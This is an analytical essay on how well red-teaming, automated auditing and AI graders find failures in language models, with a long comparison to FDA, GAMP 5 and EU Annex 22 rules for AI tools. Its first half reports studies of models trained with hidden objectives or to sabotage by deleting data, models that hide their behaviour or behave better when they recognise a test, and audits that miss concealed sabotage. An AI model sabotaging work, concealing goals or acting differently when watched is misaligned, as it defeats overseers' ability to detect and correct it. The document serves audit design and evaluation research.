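*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that writes scenarios designed to bring out one chosen behaviour, runs them on a model and scores the transcripts from 1 to 10. The researchers instructed a model to become more and more peppy during a conversation, then had four different models act out the same scenarios with it, and the same judge scored all the transcripts. With GPT-5 running the conversations, the peppy model scored only about one point higher than the ordinary one. With the other three models, the gap was about six points. A developer who used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the behaviour was barely present.

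A lower score can also come from a change in the test. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool for automated audits like the one of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the company made the scenarios in the second version more realistic, because capable models can recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. The changes cut the rate at which Claude models showed signs of recognising a test by a median of 47%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and found that some of the models had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave, which was now less obvious.

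### Planting known failures

One way to measure the strength of a search is to hide failures in a model and count how many the search finds. Software engineers have done the same with deliberate bugs. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate without telling them what it was. Three teams found it.

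Suppose the developer makes 40 copies of its chatbot and trains a different failure into each, such as dangerous advice about one medicine. The red-teamer gets the same budget for every copy and isn't told what to look for. It finds the planted failure in 26 of the 40, or 65%. On the real chatbot, it finds 13 kinds of failure that staff confirm. The estimate of the total is:

total kinds of failure = kinds found / share of planted failures found = 13 / 0.65 = 20

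The red-teamer has therefore probably missed about seven failures. With only 40 planted failures, the true detection rate could be from about 50% to 78%, so the total number of failures could be between 17 and 26 from sampling error alone.

The same test also helps in interpreting a clean run. If the chatbot had three kinds of failure and the red-teamer had an independent 65% chance of finding each, it would miss all three only 4% of the time. A clean run would therefore be good evidence against three or more kinds of failure, but weaker evidence against two, which the red-teamer would miss 12% of the time.

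All of this assumes that planted failures are as hard to find as natural ones. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the difficulty can vary. The researchers trained 14 hidden behaviours, from flattery to a subtle loyalty to Russia's interests, into copies of an open model in four ways, producing 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator found the behaviour in an average of 51% of runs on the easiest group of 14 models and 22% on the hardest, although both groups had the same behaviours.

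If the chatbot's natural failures were harder to find than the planted ones by that same factor of 2.3, the detection rate would be 28% instead of 65%. The 13 failures found would then imply a total of about 46, with 33 still hidden. After a clean run, the developer could conclude with similar confidence only that there were fewer than ten kinds of failure.

A developer could still write a minimum detection rate for planted failures into the red-teamer's operational requirements. This would prevent the developer from relying on a red-teamer that finds almost nothing. The result would support a claim only about failures like the planted ones, so the developer would have to argue that the real ones are similar.

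### What automated auditors found and missed

Researchers have run several tests of this kind on the automated auditors that AI companies use. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri on all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

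The table puts the results beside those of Bloom and AuditBench.

| Test | Planted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom, told which behaviour to measure | 10 quirks | Clearly higher scores than the ordinary model for 9 |
| Automated auditor alone | 3 saboteurs | Found 1 |
| Automated auditor and a human researcher | The same 3 saboteurs | Found all 3 |
| AuditBench investigator, ordinary conversation only | 56 models | Found in 35.5% of runs |
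| AuditBench investigator with summaries from Petri | The same 56 models | Found in 30.9% of runs |
| AuditBench investigator with the best added tool | The same 56 models | Found in 58.0% of runs |

Bloom did well, but its users tell it what to look for. Its one failure was on the self-promotion quirk, and this was not really a miss, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the model instructed to do so.

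The saboteur test shows how a report can miss something even when most individual results are right. The summaries of single transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. But many transcripts from all five models showed some misbehaviour, and the evidence against two of the saboteurs did not show up in the averages or the overall report. The human researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An authority that checked a random sample of the transcript scores would probably have accepted them.

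Treutlein and colleagues point out that the test was unusually hard in one way, because the harmless versions misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. If the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated auditor alone would have caught all three sabotaging models. But the test was also easy in that nobody had trained those models to hide. Three models is a small sample, since an auditing process that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

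In AuditBench, the investigator did worse with Petri's summaries than without them, although the summaries helped with some behaviours. It identified the planted behaviour in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, for models that agree with users even when the users are wrong, but in only 37 of 64, down from 60, for models that withhold information to protect animals. Investigators that read the summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so even accurate summaries narrowed the search.

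Sheshadri and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. In a real audit, nobody would know which guess was right, so staff would have to check all ten. The behaviours also came from narrow training, which may make them easier to find than ones that develop gradually. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might find more.

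Automated auditors depend heavily on what people think to test. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so people had to supply the ideas. Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic built, started with 111 written scenarios and had 181 in its second version. It has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

Reported failure rates also depend on the choice of scenarios. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them an incentive to sabotage. Many of these cases came from overeagerness. This shows that the failures exist, but a different set of scenarios could have produced a very different rate.

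### Estimating unseen failures from repeats

Planting failures requires training many copies of a model. Another method avoids this training and uses only a record of what the red-teamer found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If the red-teamer keeps finding the same failures, there are probably few left for it to find, but if most of its finds are new, there are probably many.

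Suppose a red-teamer has 200 successes, which staff sort into 31 kinds of failure. Twelve kinds appeared only once and six appeared twice. According to the Good–Turing formula, the chance that the next success will be a new kind is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of successes, which is 12/200, or 6%. Another formula, by the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the number of kinds not yet seen:

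unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

The estimate depends on how staff sort the failures. If they had merged four of the failures found only once into larger categories, the estimate would have fallen from 12 to about five.

A more serious limitation is that the formulas estimate only what the same red-teamer would find if it continued. If it writes only in English, they don't account for failures that appear only in Portuguese. Using two red-teamers helps a little. If one finds 20 kinds of failure, the other finds 15, and ten are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. But this assumes that the two search independently. Leading models tend to make the same mistakes, so their findings may overlap heavily however many failures exist. More overlap lowers the estimate, and failures that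 neither can find don't affect it.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A developer can learn more from a clean test run than which prompts passed. A prompt that doesn't get a harmful answer on one try might succeed once in 10,000 tries, and the developer can often measure this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to its words.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to predict failures in a much larger number of queries than they test. They found that the chance for the most dangerous query in a set grows in a regular way with the size of the set. If Q(n) is the chance that only one query in n exceeds, the relationship for large n is:

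−log(−log Q(n)) = (log n − b) / c

The constants b and c are estimated from the ten most dangerous queries in the test. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 draws a harmful answer one time in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 does so one time in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then succeed about one time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about one time in 60. A test of 1,000 queries might therefore produce no harmful answers, and the formula could still predict them after release.

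When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A forecast within that range could still be one in 60 when the true value was one in six. Across their misuse tests, the method underestimated the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

The method assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. People who want harmful answers change their approach when an attempt fails, so the assumption may be least accurate for the most dangerous queries. The researchers also checked their forecasts only up to a thousand times the size of the test. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations and expects a billion would be extrapolating a hundred times further.

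### Covering a list of hazards

Developers can also list the ways their model could cause harm and check that the tests cover each one, which is the closest substitute for requirements coverage. For machine learning, the technical report from ISO and IEC similarly recommends checking that every hazard identified in the safety analysis has test data, that the data cover the reasonable variations of each hazard, that there are enough varied examples, and that the results stay stable under small changes to the input.

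Outsiders can read such a list and point out what it lacks, which they can't do with a red-teamer's unwritten prompts. But a more detailed list leaves fewer tests for each item. If the developer combines its 40 policy clauses with three languages and four types of conversation, it has 480 combinations, and a set of 10,000 conversations has an average of about 21 for each. If none of the 21 shows a failure, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as about 13%.

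The method also assumes that the list is complete. A car maker can limit the problem by defining the roads, speeds and weather in which a driving system will operate. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable boundary, and someone will use it for a purpose that nobody listed.

### How rare a failure testing can rule out

Testing has a limit even when the test inputs perfectly represent real use. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on flights of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion failure-free hours of testing. That is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand computers running in parallel.

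They also rejected two shortcuts. Predicting reliability from how quickly testers find and fix errors still requires excessive testing. Running several separately written programs relies on the assumption that they fail independently, which nobody can confirm by experiment at such low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the most critical software often has to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level but states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

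Instead of requiring a measured failure rate for avionics software, DO-178C relies on requirements, reviews and coverage, which language models largely lack. A chatbot developer therefore has to rely more on testing than an aircraft maker does.

Testing can still support modest reliability claims, and Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that no one can scientifically justify stronger ones. A conversation takes much less time to test than an hour of flight. To show that fewer than one conversation in a million is harmful, the developer would need about three million conversations without a failure. A grader with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag 3,000 of them, which staff could read in 250 hours. Allowing for failures the grader misses would add to the work, but a large company could do it. To show that fewer than one in a billion is harmful, staff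 would have to read three million false alarms, which would take 250,000 hours.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because if a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, up to 100 of them would be harmful. If the developer starts with no idea of the failure rate, 10,000 conversations without a failure give only an even chance that the next 10,000 will also be free of failures, and a popular chatbot could get through those in minutes.

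One reply is that red-teaming doesn't have to show that a model never fails. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, makes a similar argument about conventional software. He shows that reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and warns that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A red-teamer's result could support a claim that readers can check part by part, such as "in 5,000 attempts on this version, a red-teamer that finds 65% of our planted failures found none".

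This reply seems right, as long as the developer doesn't use the narrow claim to justify a broad one. The people deciding on a release want to know what real users can do with the model, including users who try things that nobody planted. For that they need other safeguards, such as monitoring after release or limits on who can use the riskiest capabilities.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) makes a limited claim of this kind, that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Part of its evidence was the company's pre-release audits, which the saboteur test later examined. That test is evidence that the audits can catch a model that sabotages openly when a person reads the transcripts, but it does not show whether they would catch one that hides its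 sabotage.

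## How drug regulation accepts AI tools: the FDA framework and GAMP 5

A drug company that wants regulators to rely on an AI model's output faces much the same problem as the chatbot developer. Nobody wrote the model's weights from requirements, and testing supports only limited claims. Drug regulators therefore ask the company to state which question the output will help answer, and expect more evidence when more depends on the answer.

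The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the fullest version of this approach in its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The guidance covers models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not drug discovery or office work such as drafting a submission. The FDA drew on its experience with more than 500 submissions since 2016 that had AI components.

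### Seven steps

The company first defines the question of interest, which is the question or decision the model will help with. Second, it defines the context of use, meaning the model's exact role in answering the question and any other evidence the company will use alongside it. Third, it assesses the model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the answer depends on the model compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be, taking into account severity and probability.

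The guidance gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and all participants in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home instead. The model alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low-risk could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high. High influence and high consequence make the model risk high.

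In the second example, an AI system photographs every vial of an injectable drug and checks how full it is. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

This second rating seems generous, because the sample reduces the AI system's influence for batch-wide errors but hardly at all for isolated ones. If the filling machine is set wrongly and underfills a whole batch, the sample will show it. If one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including one, so the company depends mostly on the AI system to catch the error.

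In the fourth step, the company plans how to show that the model is credible for this use. The FDA lists what the plan may need to cover, including the model's inputs and design, its training data, how people labelled the data, and any pre-trained model the company started from, along with the data used to train it. Test data have to be independent of the training data and resemble the data the model will be used on. All performance figures need confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the company should evaluate the two together. The FDA may want very little of this for a low-risk model, and all of it or more for a high-risk one.

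The fifth step is to carry out the plan, and the sixth is to report the results and any departures from the plan. In the seventh, the company and the FDA decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can rely less on the model by adding other evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, add controls to reduce the risk, change the modelling approach, or revise or give up the context of use.

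The FDA took the main ideas of the first three steps from ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging computer models of medical devices. It covers physics-based models, such as a simulation of the stress on an implant, whose equations engineers can check separately from the results. A trained model has no such equations to check, which is probably why so much of step 4 concerns data.

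The FDA guidance was still a draft in late July 2026, and even a final version would contain only recommendations. Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI plans uncertain. The guidance's underlying ideas have still spread to voluntary joint principles that the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published in January 2026, which include a risk-based approach and a clear context of use, according to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026).

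### GAMP 5 and software assurance

The usual industry guide to validating ordinary software in drug factories is GAMP 5, from the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering. It isn't a regulation. The second edition, from 2022, sorts software into four categories, numbered 1, 3, 4 and 5 because an earlier edition dropped category 2. Category 1 is infrastructure, such as operating systems. Category 3 is a standard product used as supplied, category 4 is a product that the company configures, and category 5 is software written for the company.

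The categories indicate where errors are likely: custom software, which nobody has used before, is more likely to contain them than a standard product that thousands of customers may have used in the same way. The company then adjusts its effort according to the risk to patients, product quality and data. After assessing the supplier, it can also rely on the supplier's tests and documents rather than repeat work the supplier has done well.

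Category 5 is a safer choice than category 4 for the example grader, at least for its prompt. The grader looks like a category 4 system because the developer configures a supplier's model with a prompt and a policy. But category 4 products usually earn more trust than custom software because other customers use them for similar purposes, and few of the model's other customers use it to look for dangerous drug advice. Supplier evidence wouldn't help much either, since system cards contain little about grading.

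The society published a separate GAMP guide to artificial intelligence in 2025. It extends the same life cycle to systems that contain AI, with more attention to data and to monitoring the model in use.

The FDA's guidance on computer software assurance, final since September 2025, covers software that companies use to make medical devices or run their quality systems. The company identifies what it uses the software for and whether a failure could foreseeably compromise safety. If it could, the software has a high process risk and needs more rigorous testing, for example with written test scripts. For other software, informal testing and a short record may be enough. Under this approach, a grader whose labels support a release would need the more rigorous testing, while informal testing may be enough for one that sorts transcripts for people to read.

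### Europe's draft rule on language models

European regulators have proposed stricter limits on language models in drug manufacturing. In July 2025 the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new annex to the rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft *Annex 22* applies to AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In other uses, trained staff have to make sure that the output is suitable.

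The draft justifies its exclusion of language models by the rule about identical outputs, which is a weak basis. A language model run with Thinking Machines Lab's repeatable software would meet the rule but would still be excluded by name. The FDA's draft treats variation between runs as something to measure, which suits a grader better, and suggests repeatability studies for this.

Other parts of the draft would suit graders well. Test data should include all the relevant subgroups and have very accurate labels. The draft advises against using generative AI to produce test data or labels. Staff who have seen the test data should not train the model, or should at least work in pairs with someone who hasn't seen the data. A model with low confidence in a case should perhaps return "undecided".

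The most useful clause for graders is that acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The company therefore has to know how well its people did the job. The avionics rules have the same aim but don't require this measurement. For example, suppose a developer hides 50 harmful conversations among ordinary ones and a human reader finds 40 of them, or 80%. A grader with 85% sensitivity would meet the clause, and one with 60% would not. But with only 50 harmful conversations, the reader's true figure could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%, so the developer would need a larger test to be sure about the 85% grader.

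The draft's ban on language models may not remain in the final text. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many opposed a categorical ban and preferred rules that depend on the use and its risks. The EMA held an expert workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* describes the agency as reassessing the ban. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, and EMA (2026) minutes from a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, according to the software vendor Scilife, companies follow the existing rules on computer systems and industry practice such as GAMP 5.

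### When people review the output

Under the European draft, a company can test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but it then has to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. A compliance consultant's column in Pharmaceutical Online shows why. A drug maker used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of incidents at its factories, and the quality team approved each rating. Each rating looked reasonable, but when the consultant compared several months of ratings by site, one site had never had an incident rated above medium. The tool had learned from data from a factory that made sterile products, and this site did packaging. The tool gave low ratings when it didn't find words such as "sterile", even to some incidents that should have been rated high.

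A chatbot developer could compare its grader's labels in the same way, for example by language. If the grader flags 0.9% of English conversations and none of 1,500 Portuguese ones, someone should read many of the Portuguese ones.

The FDA enforced human review more directly in April 2026, when it sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI to write product specifications and procedures. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the letter requires an authorised person in the company's quality unit to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The article notes that the letter leaves open how much review is enough. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the vial example, in which an AI system inspects every vial and people measure only a sample. The difference may be that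 the manufacturer had apparently not checked its documents at all, while the vial system has one narrow task and is backed by independent measurements.

### AIM-NASH

Drug regulators have accepted AIM-NASH, an AI tool from PathAI that does nearly the same job as a grader. It scores images of liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease that can lead to cirrhosis and liver cancer. Pathologists in these trials judge how much fat, inflammation and scarring they see under the microscope, and they often disagree. In its opinion on the tool, the EMA describes the scoring as subjective and prone to variability.

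In March 2025, an EMA committee accepted AIM-NASH, the agency's first opinion accepting a method based on AI. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool* reports that PathAI trained the model on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, covering over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials. The committee found that the tool's readings varied less than those from the usual method, a consensus of three pathologists.

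The FDA (2025) followed in December, making AIM-NASH the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. PathAI (2025) now calls it AIM-MASH AI Assist. The FDA relied on studies in which pathologists who used the tool agreed with an expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did without it.

The tool is qualified only under narrow conditions. The model is locked, so it doesn't learn from the slides it reads, and a major change could require a new qualification. The European opinion specifies one type of slide scanner, the Aperio AT2. The pathologist has to confirm that the sample is good enough to read, look for anything else of note, and accept or reject each of the tool's scores. The FDA holds the pathologist fully responsible for the final reading.

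Avionics rules might not have required qualification here. DO-178C exempts a tool if someone verifies its output, and a pathologist who examines the whole slide and can reject any score is arguably doing that. Drug regulators still wanted evidence, and they were probably right. People tend to follow an AI system's suggestion once they see it, as the mammography study found, so a reviewer's approval is a weaker check than an independent reading. The FDA's evidence accounts for this because it comes from pathologists using the tool, not from the tool alone.

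But the evidence has a gap, because the tool learned from pathologists and the studies compared it with other pathologists. If the profession tends to overlook something, the tool will probably overlook it too and still agree with the consensus. Lower variability doesn't rule this out, because a tool can be consistently wrong.

AIM-NASH is a cloud-based tool, so its users are in the same position as developers who use a hosted grader. It could still qualify because PathAI applied for the qualification and supplied the evidence. A company running a new trial can use the tool within its context of use without justifying it from scratch. An avionics project can also reuse an earlier tool qualification, but the applicant has to show that it still applies to the new aircraft system.

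Model makers could in principle do the same for graders. For example, an outside body might qualify one version of a model for labelling English conversations of up to 40 turns. But each chatbot developer writes its own policy on harmful content, whereas pathologists across the field score MASH biopsies with the same published system. A maker could validate a grader once for everyone only if developers first agreed on a common policy, at least for the worst kinds of harm.

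### The grader in seven steps

The example grader, with its sensitivity of 60%, would go through the FDA's steps like this:

1. The question of interest is whether fewer than 1% of the new model's conversations are harmful.
2. In this context of use, the grader labels 10,000 test conversations against version 14 of the policy. Staff read the ones it flags, and nobody reads the ones it passes. The only other evidence is the doctors' two-week review, which covers medical advice.
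3. Influence is high, because outside medicine nothing else would reveal a failure that the grader missed. Consequence is high too, since a wrong answer could expose the public to dangerous advice. The model risk is therefore high.
4. The developer plans to test the grader on 200 private harmful conversations and sets a minimum sensitivity of 85%. It will use the measured sensitivity to correct the failure rate.
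5. The grader catches 120 of the 200. In the release test it flags 80 conversations, of which staff confirm 70.
6. The developer reports that the grader missed its minimum and that the corrected failure rate is about 1.2%. It also reports a departure from the plan, which is that it replaced 15 reference conversations after finding them in a public dataset.
7. The grader isn't adequate for this context of use.

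The developer would already have trouble at step 4, because for a high-risk model the FDA may want a description of the training data, which only the maker of the hosted model could supply. The developer could instead lower the risk rating by having staff read a random 1,000 of the conversations that the grader passed. If the FDA treated this case like the vials, model influence would fall and model risk would become medium.

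This is also the first of the five remedies in step 7, but it wouldn't support the claim here, because the sample would again indicate a failure rate of about 1.2%.

The other remedies are more useful. The developer could tune the prompt on more labelled failures or try a different model. It could limit the chatbot's medical advice, which would mean fewer harmful conversations but require a new test. Or it could use the grader only to choose which transcripts people read first. Running the improved grader from the earlier example on 20,000 conversations could be adequate.

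### Compared with TQL and TCL

The table sets the FDA's model risk beside the avionics and automotive levels. The FDA ratings are judgements based on its two examples.

| Use of the grader | TQL at DAL A | TCL | FDA model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels transcripts for harm, and nobody reads the passes | TQL-5 | TCL3 | High |
| The same, but staff read 1,000 random passes | TQL-5 | TCL3 | Medium |
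| Labels transcripts for rude jokes, and nobody reads the passes | TQL-5 | TCL3 | Medium at most |
| Low score justifies cancelling the doctors' review | TQL-4 | TCL3 | High |
| Scores train the model | TQL-1 | TCL3 | High |

Only the FDA's framework distinguishes between the first three rows. It gives some credit for a partial check, and it treats a grader that looks for rude jokes differently from one that looks for help with weapons. DO-178C and ISO 26262 assign both graders the same level. The FDA's framework also requires the company to report how often the model is wrong, whereas a tool can reach TQL-5 by passing tests against its requirements.

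The avionics levels handle the last two rows better. If the question is about the model as a whole, the risk rating stays high after the developer cancels the doctors' review, just as it was before. The rating would reflect the change if the developer had asked a separate question about medical advice, because the grader would have more influence on that answer. The FDA also uses the same matrix for models that inspect a product and models that help choose how to make it, whereas avionics treats a tool that can add errors more strictly than one that can only miss them.

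ISO 26262 adds a list of potential errors, which the FDA's draft lacks. A developer that considered the error "misses every conversation of one rare type" would see that 1,000 random passes are a poor safeguard against it, and might not accept the medium rating in the second row. The FDA's draft also doesn't define when added evidence is independent enough to reduce a model's influence. A developer could add a second language model as a check and claim lower influence, even if both graders miss the same things.

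An experienced reviewer would probably object to that, and the FDA's framework depends heavily on such reviewers. The agency expects to discuss the risk rating and the plan with the company, and strongly encourages the company to do so before any testing. People could reasonably disagree about whether a grader's influence is medium or high, whereas two avionics engineers who agree on the DAL and the credit claimed will usually find the same level in the table. A chatbot developer using the FDA's framework alone would have no agency to settle such disagreements, and would be rating its own grader while facing a release deadline.
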